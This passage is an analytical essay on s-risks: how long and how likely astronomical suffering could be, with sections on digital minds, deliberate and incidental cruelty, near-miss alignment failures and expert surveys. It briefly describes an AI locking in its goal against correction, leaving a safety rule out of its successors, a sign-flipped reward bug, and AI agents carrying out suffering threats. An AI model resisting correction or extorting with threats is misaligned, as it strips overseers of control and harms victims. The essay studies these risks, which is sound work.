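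Matter itself may not last for ever. According to *A Dying Universe*, protons survive for at least 10³² years, but if they eventually decay, dead stars will slowly disintegrate. In *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants*, Falcke, Wondrak and van Suijlekom (2024) argue that the curvature of space turns dense objects into radiation even without proton decay. They calculate that neutron stars last at most about 10⁶⁸ years and that white dwarfs last longer, but not for ever. Their method extends Stephen Hawking's theory of evaporating black holes to ordinary matter, a contested step. Either way, physicists usually expect "heat death", a cold and nearly uniform state with no usable energy left.

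The expansion of the universe also limits the number of victims. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) estimates that anything leaving Earth today could travel at most about 16.6 billion light years, measured in present-day distances. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) explains that this limit exists only because the expansion is accelerating. According to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), our local group of galaxies will be cut off from the others in about 100 billion years, and civilisations will lose most of the matter they could in principle have colonised.

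The end could also come much sooner. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports that new galaxy surveys hint at a remote possibility that the expansion will reverse and the universe will collapse in a "Big Crunch". In one model from a Cornell-led team, the crunch comes roughly 20 billion years from now, according to Space Daily's *After two decades in which standard cosmology favoured endless expansion* (2026). But the physicist Frank Tipler argued that life could go on for ever in a collapsing universe, because an advanced civilisation could draw enough energy from the collapse to fit an endless amount of experience into a finite time.

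Physics therefore makes astronomically long suffering more likely than endless suffering, but doesn't quite rule out the latter. A victim could not tell the difference, but it matters in expected-value calculations. An infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit, however improbable the loss is, while a finite loss can in principle be outweighed.

Suffering would end long before the stars go out unless something kept it going, because regimes fall and machines break down. AI could make a bad situation last much longer, because an agent that pursues a goal has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, including in its own successors. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* treats this "lock-in" as a main reason to worry about AI in particular.

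### S-risks and hyperexistential risks

S-risks are defined by the amount of suffering involved, which need not last forever. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), Althaus and Gloor define them as risks of events that cause suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to the future suffering that people can expect and influence. Sotala and Gloor instead require that the suffering be severe and far exceed all suffering in Earth's history to date.

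The two definitions can classify the same event differently. For example, an event might cause a thousand times as much suffering as Earth's whole history, in a future already likely to contain a billion times as much. It would be an s-risk under Sotala and Gloor's 2017 definition but far too small to count under the 2016 one. The 2017 definition is easier to apply because it doesn't require a forecast of all future suffering, although nobody has measured the past total either. Both definitions require an enormous amount of suffering. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, says that today's animal farming does not qualify, because an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude.

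Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* uses a different baseline. It applies the term "hyperexistential risk" to any artificial general intelligence whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. The paperclips stand for a future with no value, so a hyperexistential catastrophe is one that makes the future worse than that.

Althaus and Gloor separate the terms with an example in which an event creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. Roughly 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, so the unhappy beings would outnumber them by about 100 trillion to one, and the event is clearly an s-risk. But there are ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. If each happy life counts as +1 and each unhappy life as −1, the future is worth 10³⁵ − 10²⁵, or 99.99999999 per cent of its value without the unhappy beings.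 It would be bad overall only if one unhappy life counted for more than ten billion happy ones. Some people hold that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, and they would call this future a disaster.

| Term | What the suffering is compared with | Does the 10²⁵ case qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| S-risk (Althaus and Gloor) | Expected future suffering that people can influence | Yes, according to Althaus and Gloor |
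| S-risk (Sotala and Gloor) | All suffering on Earth so far | Yes, if the suffering is severe |
| Net suffering outcome (Sotala and Gloor) | The number of mostly happy lives at the time | No |
| Hyperexistential risk (Yudkowsky) | Everyone's quick death and an empty future | Only if suffering counts at least ten billion times as much |

Sotala and Gloor call the gravest case a "pan-generational net suffering outcome", in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones among all the lives that will ever exist. Counting lives this way is crude, because a future in which 49 per cent of people were in agony and 51 per cent were mildly content would not qualify.

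The 10²⁵ case shows that, on most views of value, an s-risk need not be hyperexistential, although LessWrong's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* suggests that arguably all s-risks are. A hyperexistential risk also need not be an s-risk. If the whole human population spent its last century in lives worse than death and then died out, that would be worse than a quick extinction, but the total suffering might not vastly exceed everything that humans and animals have suffered already. The same page notes that extinction and an s-risk can happen together. For example, an AI might wipe out humanity and then simulate many alien civilisations full of suffering.

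### Whether digital minds can suffer

Most of the largest scenarios involve minds that run on computers. Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could colonise tens of millions of galaxies. No biological population could come close to that size. If computers can't suffer, only humans, animals and other evolved beings could be victims, and the worst outcomes would be many orders of magnitude smaller.

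Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts, including AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were 90 per cent that such minds are possible in principle, 20 per cent that someone would create one by 2030 and 65 per cent by 2100. Respondents also expected numbers to grow quickly, and thought that within five years of the first digital mind, all digital minds together might have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. They disagreed about whether that welfare would be good or bad on balance, but leaned slightly towards good. The sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge, so the 90 per cent is better read as the opinion of interested specialists than of scientists in general.

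An AI system might have experiences without being able to feel agony. The main argument that AI systems would suffer starts from evolution. Pain guides behaviour in a wide range of animals, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to make an agent avoid damage, so the designer of a worker robot might end up using it too. Sotala and Gloor add that negative emotions tend to trigger specific responses, such as fleeing, while positive ones encourage play and exploration. An AI building obedient workers might find negative emotions more useful and leave out the positive ones.

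Programmers often train AI systems with rewards and penalties, but it is not obvious that a negative number in a program is painful. In many such training problems, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so a system trained on scores from −1 to 0 should learn the same thing as one trained on scores from 0 to 1. We don't know whether feelings work the same way, but if they do, a designer could replace pain with smaller pleasures. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds of this kind, motivated by "gradients of bliss".

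The risk also depends on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. If a short algorithm is enough for suffering, an indifferent AI could accidentally create enormous numbers of suffering minds. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested, accidental suffering would be much rarer.

### Suffering as a by-product

Baumann calls an s-risk "incidental" when the suffering is a side effect of pursuing another goal. Factory farming is a smaller-scale example. Farmers don't want animals to suffer, but cramped conditions make meat cheap. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from at least 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion by 2020. If a thousand planets each farmed animals at today's rate, they would kill 70 trillion a year. For that to happen, people would have to settle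 those planets, keep eating animals there, and find no cheaper substitute. Meat grown from cells might well be cheaper by then, so factory farming is probably more important as a precedent than as a future cause.

The closest digital equivalent is forced labour. Sotala and Gloor quote a passage in which Bostrom imagines a worker on a steep treadmill whose next break will be their death, 49 years away. Bostrom argues that nobody knows whether happy minds would be the most productive. If anxious minds worked harder, competition could fill an economy with them. The economist Robin Hanson expects digital workers to be generally happy even though they would spend most of their time working. Sotala and Gloor object that his forecast depends on workers' well-being happening to be profitable.

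Whether a civilisation designs its workers to be contented depends largely on how much time or output it would lose by doing so. West thinks that people are generally "not evil, just lazy" and give up cruel practices once a better technology is cheaper. A civilisation with even a little compassion will probably design contented workers if it takes an extra afternoon, but many won't if it halves output. An AI with no compassion wouldn't do it even if the loss were trivial.

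A well-meaning AI might also accept suffering to avoid delay. One of Bostrom's estimates is that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. Sotala and Gloor note that a strictly utilitarian superintelligence that took this figure literally might send out robots that suffer, because designing better ones would take time.

Simulations could also produce suffering as a by-product. Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of conscious beings inside a computer. An AI might study human psychology by simulating people in enough detail for them to be conscious, then delete them. It might also rerun evolution, with all its hunger and predation, to estimate how common alien civilisations are. People might create conscious characters for violent games. The research cases depend on the AI needing enough detail to make the simulated beings conscious, and it isn't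 clear that it would. Weather forecasters get good results without simulating each molecule, and a superintelligence might be able to predict people with similarly little detail.

### Suffering inflicted on purpose

Few people want others to suffer for its own sake, but some who do have ruled countries. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites research showing that sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and manipulativeness tend to occur together, which suggests that people who enjoy cruelty may also be unusually likely to seek power and good at getting it. The wish to punish is far more common than sadism, and a ruler accountable to no one could punish people without limit.

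For this to become an s-risk, such a person or group would have to gain control of very powerful AI, the AI would have to obey, and nobody else could be able to stop them. Past tyrants depended on soldiers and officials who could desert, and the tyrants eventually died. A ruler with obedient machines and a greatly extended life wouldn't depend on such people and could rule for much longer. An AI that reliably did what its owner wanted would therefore make the danger worse. This is one of the few scenarios that could involve people alive today and doesn't require digital minds, although the scale could be far greater if the victims were digital.

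Extreme suffering could also occur if power were widely shared. Sotala and Gloor consider a future in which a superintelligence gives every living person a planet or a galaxy to run, with no rules about what happens there. They think that among billions of owners, some would almost certainly be cruel.

Conflict between powerful agents could also cause suffering, even if none of them wants it for its own sake. If one side cares about preventing suffering, the other can try to win concessions by threatening to cause it. Carrying out the threat leaves both sides worse off, so rational agents should reach a deal first. Human governments have the same incentive to make a deal but still go to war, often because each side misjudges the other's strength or can't trust the other to keep a bargain. AI systems might be better at judging each other's strength and establishing trust, for instance by letting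 the other side inspect their code. The scenario therefore requires at least two agents of comparable power, one that cares about suffering and another willing to exploit that, and a failure to reach agreement.

### Nature on other planets

Wild animals suffer from hunger, disease and predators without anyone intending it. Baumann calls such suffering a natural s-risk if it occurs on an astronomical scale, for example because many planets have animal life. He worries less about this type than the others because astronomers have seen no sign of life elsewhere and he knows of no reason to expect a new natural source of suffering.

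People or AI systems could, however, spread wildlife to other planets by making them habitable or by sending microbes to them. Baumann counts the resulting suffering as incidental, because it would result from somebody's choice. This would require a civilisation that valued wild nature enough to spread it but chose not to protect the animals, which is roughly how most people treat wild animals now. It would also be slow if it began with microbes, which took billions of years to give rise to animals on Earth. Unlike most of the other scenarios, this one doesn't require conscious computers, but there is little economic reason to put wildlife on distant planets.

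### Why an indifferent AI more plausibly kills than torments

An AI with no interest in humans would have little reason to torture them. Most goals an AI could have don't involve suffering. If its goal is to make paperclips, human bodies and farmland are raw material, and keeping billions of people alive and conscious would waste resources. Yudkowsky writes that pursuing most simple goals would rearrange the universe in a way that "merely kills us", and he calls a hyperexistential catastrophe "a much smaller target". To cause one, an AI would have to pick out particular states of conscious beings and maintain them.

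People who worry about s-risks mostly accept this for humans, but reply that the victims would be other minds. Althaus and Gloor list what an indifferent AI might build on a galactic scale: worker robots, factories, and supercomputers that simulate the Earth's past. It would create suffering minds "for even the slightest benefit" to its goals. Evolution, another process without compassion, produced a vast amount of animal suffering. On this account, an indifferent AI might well cause both extinction and an s-risk.

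Althaus and Gloor also argue that many unlikely routes can add up. In an invented example, ten independent routes to an s-risk, each with a 1 per cent chance, would give about a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰). But the routes aren't independent, because most of them require digital minds that can suffer. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that digital minds can suffer and, if they can, each route has a 10 per cent chance. Each route still has a 1 per cent chance overall, but the combined chance falls to 6.5 per cent and could never exceed 10 per cent, however many routes there were. The bigger problem is that the total depends on the chance assigned to each route. If that were one in a million, ten routes would add up to only about one in 100,000.

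Althaus and Gloor concede that an indifferent AI might also create happy minds by accident, and that evolution produced pleasure along with pain. They answer that anyone who gives even somewhat more weight to suffering than to happiness should expect the harm to outweigh the benefit. They also think that what people value is complicated, so a process not aimed at it will more easily produce bad outcomes than good ones. This second point seems weaker than the first because, although a meaningful life may be complicated, simple pleasure might be no harder to produce by accident than simple pain.

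### AI that is almost aligned

If torment is a small target, an AI that ignores suffering is unlikely to aim for it. But an AI that tries to prevent suffering must have some way of recognising it. Yudkowsky imagines an AI with an exact representation of human values, V. Changing one sign would make it pursue −V, the worst future by human standards. This kind of mistake, called a "near miss", would be worse the closer the designers came to success, because the AI would have a more accurate representation of what to avoid.

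A sign error in real training code has already reversed an AI's goal, though harmlessly. OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made the model produce as much of it as possible, as the Center on Long-Term Risk recounts from a 2019 paper. Such an error could cause a catastrophe only if nobody noticed it until the AI was too powerful to correct, and a model that consistently does the opposite of what its developers want should be easy to spot in testing.

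Subtler errors might be harder to catch. An AI might care about conscious minds but misunderstand happiness, and fill the universe with beings that it wrongly believes to be content. It might also learn the wrong lesson from human history. Sotala and Gloor mention Victorian opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth, who feared that the drugs would cause "improper" dreams and considered this worse than the mother's pain. An AI that gave too much weight to such values could be close to human values in most respects and still tolerate, or even celebrate, a great deal of suffering.

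Yudkowsky considers using a decoy to protect against a flipped sign. The designers would tell the AI that the worst possible thing is a piece of paper with a certain meaningless string on it, so that an inverted AI would fill the universe with paper instead of torturing anyone. He thinks this would fail because a clever AI would see that the paper was a threat only while the rule existed, and would leave the rule out of its successors. He would prefer that early systems never learn a full account of human values, and that their trainers label death and everything worse as just "bad", so that the AI couldn't tell them apart and aim for something worse than death. But such an AI also couldn't tell that a painless death is better than endless torture, which might matter if those were ever the only options left.

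The near-miss problem leads to disagreement about whether alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, reduces s-risks. Sotala and Gloor expect that it generally does, since hardly anyone wants astronomical suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk is less sure, because partial progress could turn an AI that would have killed everyone into one that nearly shares human values, and could also give a cruel ruler a more obedient tool. Both could be right about different stages of progress. If complete failure leads mostly to extinction and complete success to a good future, the danger of torment would be greatest somewhere in between, so better alignment would increase it at first and reduce it later. Nobody has shown that the risk follows this pattern, or where today's methods would fall in it.

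## How likely such outcomes are

How much these scenarios should count in a decision depends heavily on how likely they are. People already guard against risks far smaller than 1 per cent. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, yet pilots practise for it in simulators. Governments pay astronomers to track large asteroids, although the chance that a "planet killer" hits Earth in a given century is roughly one in a million or lower. If the chance of lasting extreme suffering is 1 per cent, or even one in 100,000, it calls for the same kind of precautions, and more of them because so much is at stake.

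A probability of 10⁻²⁰, by contrast, is roughly the chance that two fair lotteries, each with everyone alive as an entrant, both pick the same person named in advance. Nobody has records that could be used to distinguish 10⁻²⁰ from 10⁻²⁵, and whether to act on such a number depends on the right theory of how to treat tiny probabilities. Nobody can give an exact probability for extreme suffering, but knowing which of these two ranges it falls in would help a great deal.

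### What the surveys asked

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, the panel that also forecast AI's effects on disease and life expectancy, how likely an AI-related catastrophe is to kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 1, 5 and 10 per cent if progress is rapid. Both optimists and pessimists thought that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some doubted that a disaster would grow so large, because they expected smaller ones to prompt protective rules first.

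A disaster could kill ten per cent of the world, about 830 million people, and still leave the survivors a good future, while a regime that kept everyone alive in misery would not reach that death toll. Another LEAP question is slightly more relevant to such a regime. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. However, most authoritarian governments do not torment their whole population, and none has been permanent.

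People who work on AI safety give much higher figures. In February 2026, before a summit for leaders in the field, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25 per cent, the mean 34 per cent and the range 5 to 95 per cent. Most people at such a summit chose their work because they already thought the risk was high, so the median is weak evidence of expert opinion in general.

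"Disempowerment" also meant different things to different attendees. One put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. The 25 per cent figure therefore covers extinction, a comfortable loss of control and possibly a miserable one, in unknown proportions. The attendees did worry about tyranny, since 43 of the 59 wanted the field to do more to prevent people from using AI to seize power.

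Several researchers gave figures or warnings in September 2026, again about death or loss of control. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10 per cent or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. A departing safety researcher at Anthropic put it at more than 10 per cent within the next ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

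AI researchers as a whole sound less alarmed. AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed them repeatedly since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, from 2024, and describes their views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published at top AI venues. One version of the extinction question in that round covered human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience at that event, a discussion of AI risk at Harvard University, averaged 50.5 per cent on a similar question before the discussion began,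 which shows how much these averages depend on who is surveyed.

Self-selection is also the usual complaint about the AI Impacts surveys, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the criticism that they are biased towards alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this fairly well. Only 15 per cent of the people it contacted took part in 2023, but the invitation did not mention risk. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5 per cent median as everyone else, so it is unlikely that worried specialists produced the result. The 5 per cent may still be inaccurate, since people who have hardly thought about a subject may not be good at forecasting it, and AI Impacts itself treats the answers as rough guesses.

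The surveys also ask respondents to assign probabilities to five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", of machines outperforming people at every task. In 2016 the median answers were 20 per cent for extremely good and 5 per cent for extremely bad, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2023, Grace and colleagues report, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of this group still put at least 5 per cent on extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 per cent put at least 5 per cent on extremely good ones.

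The survey question's example of an "extremely bad" outcome is human extinction, so that category includes both painless extinction and endless torture. Someone who gives the category 5 per cent can't consistently give more than 5 per cent to a future of mostly unbearable lives. But they could give more to an s-risk, because some s-risks may fall outside the category. For example, Althaus and Gloor's mostly happy future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings counts as an s-risk, yet many respondents would call it "extremely good".

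*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, including risks to the welfare of AI systems. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. Assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The figure for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons development, was 21.5 per cent. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-wide damage to, for example, democracy. Hurricane Katrina's damage exceeded the financial threshold, so these percentages are not comparable with LEAP's.

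None of the ten areas of harm on the severity scale treated AI systems as able to suffer, so the researchers told the experts to adapt the human and civil rights column to AI. Many found this difficult, and some said their ratings reflected confusion about the question, so Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main figure. They state that all 24 risks, presumably including AI welfare, had more than a 5 per cent chance of catastrophic harm even with practical safeguards, but this is not an estimate of the probability of mass digital suffering.

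Caviola and Saad's survey comes closest to the subject, because the largest scenarios involve digital minds. Their 67 experts gave digital minds a 40 per cent chance of existing by 2040 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. The median AI researcher in a larger survey they cite also gave a 50 per cent chance by 2050, so the experts' enthusiasm for the topic may not have skewed their timing much. Those who expected digital minds to fare well mentioned that people might design them for well-being and that the minds might be able to modify themselves. Those who expected them to fare badly mentioned neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training. The group leaned slightly towards expecting positive total welfare, but the total could be positive even if a large minority were in agony.

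| Survey | Worst outcome in the question | Main answer | Does it ask about extreme suffering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2% (slow AI progress) or 10% (rapid) by 2100 | No |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Median 25% by 2100 | No |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% | No, though its "extremely bad" box has room for it |
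| Saeri and colleagues | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar | At least 10% within five years for 18 of 24 risks | Barely, on a scale made for human harms |
| Caviola and Saad | Negative total welfare of digital minds | No consensus | Only about the balance of welfare |

### Estimates of extreme suffering itself

None of these surveys estimated the probability of astronomical suffering, and most researchers who specialise in it don't either. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* says nobody can calculate the probability precisely and argues only that it is too high to ignore. Daniel went a little further in his 2017 talk, calling s-risks "not much more unlikely" than extinction from AI because much the same technology would make both possible. Taken at face value, this would put s-risks at about one per cent, but "not much more unlikely" could mean half as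 likely or one-fiftieth as likely.

People have studied extinction from AI for longer than s-risks, and their estimates of its likelihood still differ enormously, so there is no reason to expect better agreement about s-risks. Saeri and colleagues mention a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI at roughly 3 per cent this century. Individual answers ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 per cent at the 95th, excluding seven people who answered zero.

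A probability as low as 10⁻²⁰ seems far too confident, given how little is known about consciousness or about politics over centuries. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed gave a 65 per cent chance that digital minds will exist by 2100. For the scenarios that need such minds, a risk near 10⁻²⁰ would require the remaining conditions to be close to impossible in combination, as they would be if there were ten of them, each independent and each with a 1 per cent chance.

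But the same method can also give a figure far below 1 per cent. With four further conditions at 10 per cent each, the result is 0.65 × 0.1⁴, or about one in 15,000. A sceptic and a worrier can both choose defensible conditions and reach estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand. Literally endless suffering is less likely than any of these figures, because it also requires that the usual physical arguments for a finite supply of energy are wrong or that there is a way around the limit.

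### The case that the risk is not negligible

The Center for Reducing Suffering gives four reasons for taking s-risks seriously: they could come about in many separate ways, the mechanisms are familiar, technology is making new harms possible, and the future population could be huge.

Cruelty, indifference and nature have all caused mass suffering before. An s-risk would need one of them to operate on a far larger scale, which is more plausible than a wholly new kind of evil. But people have also reduced suffering, for example by abolishing legal slavery almost everywhere and inventing anaesthesia, so forecasters who extend the bad trends into space should extend the good ones too. Factory farming is the most worrying precedent because it grew while people were becoming richer and, in many other respects, kinder.

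Technology adds to the danger partly by creating harms that nobody has foreseen. People in 1850 could not have predicted radiation burns, and any current list of pathways to astronomical suffering is probably incomplete too. This is a good reason to raise one's estimate of the risk a little, but it doesn't tell us by how much. Technology also brings benefits that people in 1850 could not have predicted, such as antibiotics.

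The larger the future population, the smaller the share of it that has to suffer for the total to count as an s-risk. With 10³⁵ future beings, an s-risk with 10²⁵ victims requires misery for only one being in ten billion, and it would be surprising if a civilisation of that size kept misery any rarer. So if humanity or its machines spread across many galaxies, some s-risk in this sense may be quite likely. But a larger population mainly raises the probability of a mostly happy future with a miserable minority. It does little to raise the probability of a future in which most lives are worse than death. An estimate of the probability of "s-risks" needs to specify which of the two it covers, because the first could be hundreds of times as likely as the second.

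### How separate pathways add up

The argument from many pathways, which Althaus and Gloor also make, works even if some routes are more likely than others. In an invented example, an s-risk could come about through miserable digital workers (2 per cent), a cruel ruler with lasting control (1 per cent), threats that rival AI systems carry out (0.5 per cent) or wildlife spread to other planets (0.1 per cent). If these routes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.999, or about 3.6 per cent. The most likely route accounts for more than half of that, and the wildlife route adds only about 0.1 percentage points.

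Dependence between the routes can lower the total, but only within limits. The chance of at least one happening is never lower than the chance of the most likely route and never higher than the sum of the chances of all of them. Here the limits are 2 and 3.6 per cent, so whether the routes are independent makes little difference. It matters far more when the total comes from many unlikely routes. A thousand routes with a chance of one in 100,000 each give a total of about 1 per cent if they are independent, but only one in 100,000 if they all happen together or not at all.

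The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that ruling out one route would not rule out the others, since animal farming and tyranny would remain possible even if digital minds were proved impossible. That is true, but without digital minds those two would need a great many inhabited planets to reach an astronomical scale. Nearly every route also requires that nobody with enough power wants to stop it. The Center says that to avoid an s-risk "we must win every way", yet one humane and capable government with control over space settlement could block most of the routes at once, while a brutal one might open most of them. Both possibilities concentrate the bad outcomes in the same few futures, which makes the chance of at least one occurring lower than if the routes were independent.

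A longer list also isn't necessarily evidence of a larger risk. Someone could split "factory farming in space" into chickens, fish and insects, give each the original 1 per cent, and get a total of nearly 3 per cent although nothing had changed. Psychological experiments suggest that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen, but also tend to give a category more total probability when it is split into vivid examples. Writers who set out to find routes to suffering will also find more of them than writers looking for routes to happiness. A comparable list of happy accidents would include AI systems that enjoy their work and conscious programs that happen to feel pleasure.

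### What agents aim at

Many people want a happy universe and almost nobody wants one full of agony, so if powerful agents mostly get what they aim for, extremely good futures should be much more likely than extremely bad ones. Some people who prioritise s-risks agree. They argue that a civilisation might create a near-perfect future on purpose, whereas one that is almost as bad as possible would require things to go wrong in a very specific way. But they think it is reasonable to treat moderately good and moderately bad futures as about equally likely.

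The usual reply is that most suffering is a by-product. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that whoever controls the long-run future deliberately fills it with flourishing, and a 0.01 per cent chance that they deliberately fill it with suffering. Counting only these deliberate outcomes, flourishing is 1,000 times as likely as suffering. In the other 90 per cent or so of cases, they pursue something else, such as growth, prestige or an arbitrary goal like making paperclips. If one in a hundred of those futures contains astronomical suffering as a side effect, that adds 0.9 per cent to the risk, and the ratio drops to about 11 to 1. Deliberate cruelty then makes up only about 1 per cent of the risk, so nearly all of the risk remains even if the argument from aims is completely right about what people want.

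How rarely anyone aims to cause suffering regains some importance once we consider the amount of suffering as well as its probability. Accidental suffering is only as severe as the process that causes it requires, but someone who wanted agony could use every available resource to produce it. In this example, accidental suffering is 90 times as likely as deliberate torment, so deliberate torment accounts for most of the expected suffering if it would produce more than 90 times as much.

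The aims of the powerful also protect only those they care about. Slave owners and factory farmers wanted good outcomes for themselves, their families and perhaps their customers. It seems plausible that better technology will make compassion easier, and that even weak concern will eventually be enough to spare those whom people recognise as victims. But people won't make even a small sacrifice to prevent suffering they don't believe exists, and the experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad expected the public to significantly underestimate how much digital minds can feel.

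## How much happiness or relief could outweigh extreme suffering

Agreement about the probabilities would not settle whether a future is worth having. Two people might both expect a hundred years of happiness for every year of equally intense suffering. One might call that a good future with a serious flaw, while the other might think that no amount of pleasure for some makes up for agony in others. They disagree about the exchange rate, which is how many units of happiness it takes to outweigh one unit of suffering of the same size and length. (The same number goes into some models of when to launch a superintelligence.)

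Suppose *k* units of happiness are needed to offset one unit of suffering. A future with *H* units of happiness and *S* units of suffering then has a value of *H* − *k* × *S*, and is good overall if *H* ÷ *S* is greater than the exchange rate *k*. *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* distinguishes these two ratios because *k* is a moral judgement and *H* ÷ *S* is a forecast. An optimist with a high exchange rate can therefore reach the same verdict as a pessimist with a low one.

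The formula needs a common unit for happiness and suffering, but Ord points out in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) that they have no natural one. The most workable unit is how much each adds to or takes from a person's wellbeing. An hour of torture might then count as many thousands of units and a pleasant walk as one. So even someone who gives equal weight to a unit of happiness and a unit of suffering would not think that a pleasant walk makes up for an hour of torture.

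### Classical utilitarianism

Classical utilitarians hold that a unit of happiness anywhere cancels a unit of suffering anywhere. They reason that an outcome is as good as the total wellbeing in it, that a unit of happiness and a unit of suffering change a person's wellbeing by equal and opposite amounts, and that it makes no difference whose wellbeing it is. The second premise has some support from everyday life. People put up with discomfort at the gym, or sprint for the bus to reach the theatre on time, and Ord thinks that such trades can clearly improve their lives.

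The third premise is much easier to doubt. The person who sprints for the bus also sees the play, but in a future that runs on miserable digital workers, somebody else enjoys the results of their work. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* describes the view, held by the psychologist Richard Ryder, that pleasure can outweigh suffering only within one person's life. The philosopher Clark Wolf accepts that pleasure is good but denies that it cancels pain at all.

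A classical utilitarian can reply that everyone accepts trades between people. Holiday traffic kills and maims some bystanders, largely so that other people can enjoy themselves, and hardly anyone wants to ban it. This is a better example than a vaccination programme, which injures a few patients to protect millions from illness and so only weighs suffering against suffering. Attitudes to holiday traffic suggest that most people accept some exchange rate between one person's pleasure and another's pain, at least when the risk is small and widely shared. They don't show that people would accept the same rate for decades of torture.

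### Extra weight for suffering

Karl Popper wrote that suffering makes "a direct moral appeal", but that there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is doing well. If a greater need creates a stronger claim, relieving a unit of suffering matters more than adding a unit of happiness. If the contented person's extra pleasure still counts for something, outweighing one unit of suffering takes more than one unit of happiness, but a finite amount. Ord calls this position weak negative utilitarianism.

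His main objection is that it can imply that choices that are better for everyone are wrong. Suppose each person in a community wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness, which would leave each of them 5 units better off. At an exchange rate of ten, the value of each person's choice is 10 − 10 × 5 = −40, and the theory implies that somebody ought to stop them.

Defenders could answer by giving suffering extra weight only when the happiness goes to someone else. This would allow the theatregoer to sprint for the bus. But the exchange rate would then partly measure how unfair it is to make one person suffer for another's pleasure, rather than only how bad suffering is. This hardly changes the verdict on the worst AI scenarios, because the victims and the beneficiaries are nearly always different beings.

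The exchange rate needed to change someone's priorities depends on how much happiness and suffering they expect the future to contain. Lukas Gloor, who helped write two of the definitions of s-risks, calls a moral view "downside-focused" if, given the facts, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely. He estimates very roughly that a view qualifies if it requires more than 100 units of extreme happiness to outweigh one of extreme suffering, or perhaps 1,000 to be cautious. The cut-off is that high because he expects a civilisation to create happiness on purpose, and so to produce far more happiness than suffering. If the expected future were bad enough, even classical utilitarianism would be downside-focused.

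Gloor argues that people with such views should give s-risks priority over creating a utopia, and generally over preventing extinction, unless they also care strongly about people now alive. He still thinks they should probably support work on AI alignment, with precautions against near misses, and should cooperate with people who have other values.

### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

Some people think that no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering beyond some threshold, even if it can outweigh headaches and broken legs. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives this view from premises that many people find plausible, although he doesn't endorse it.

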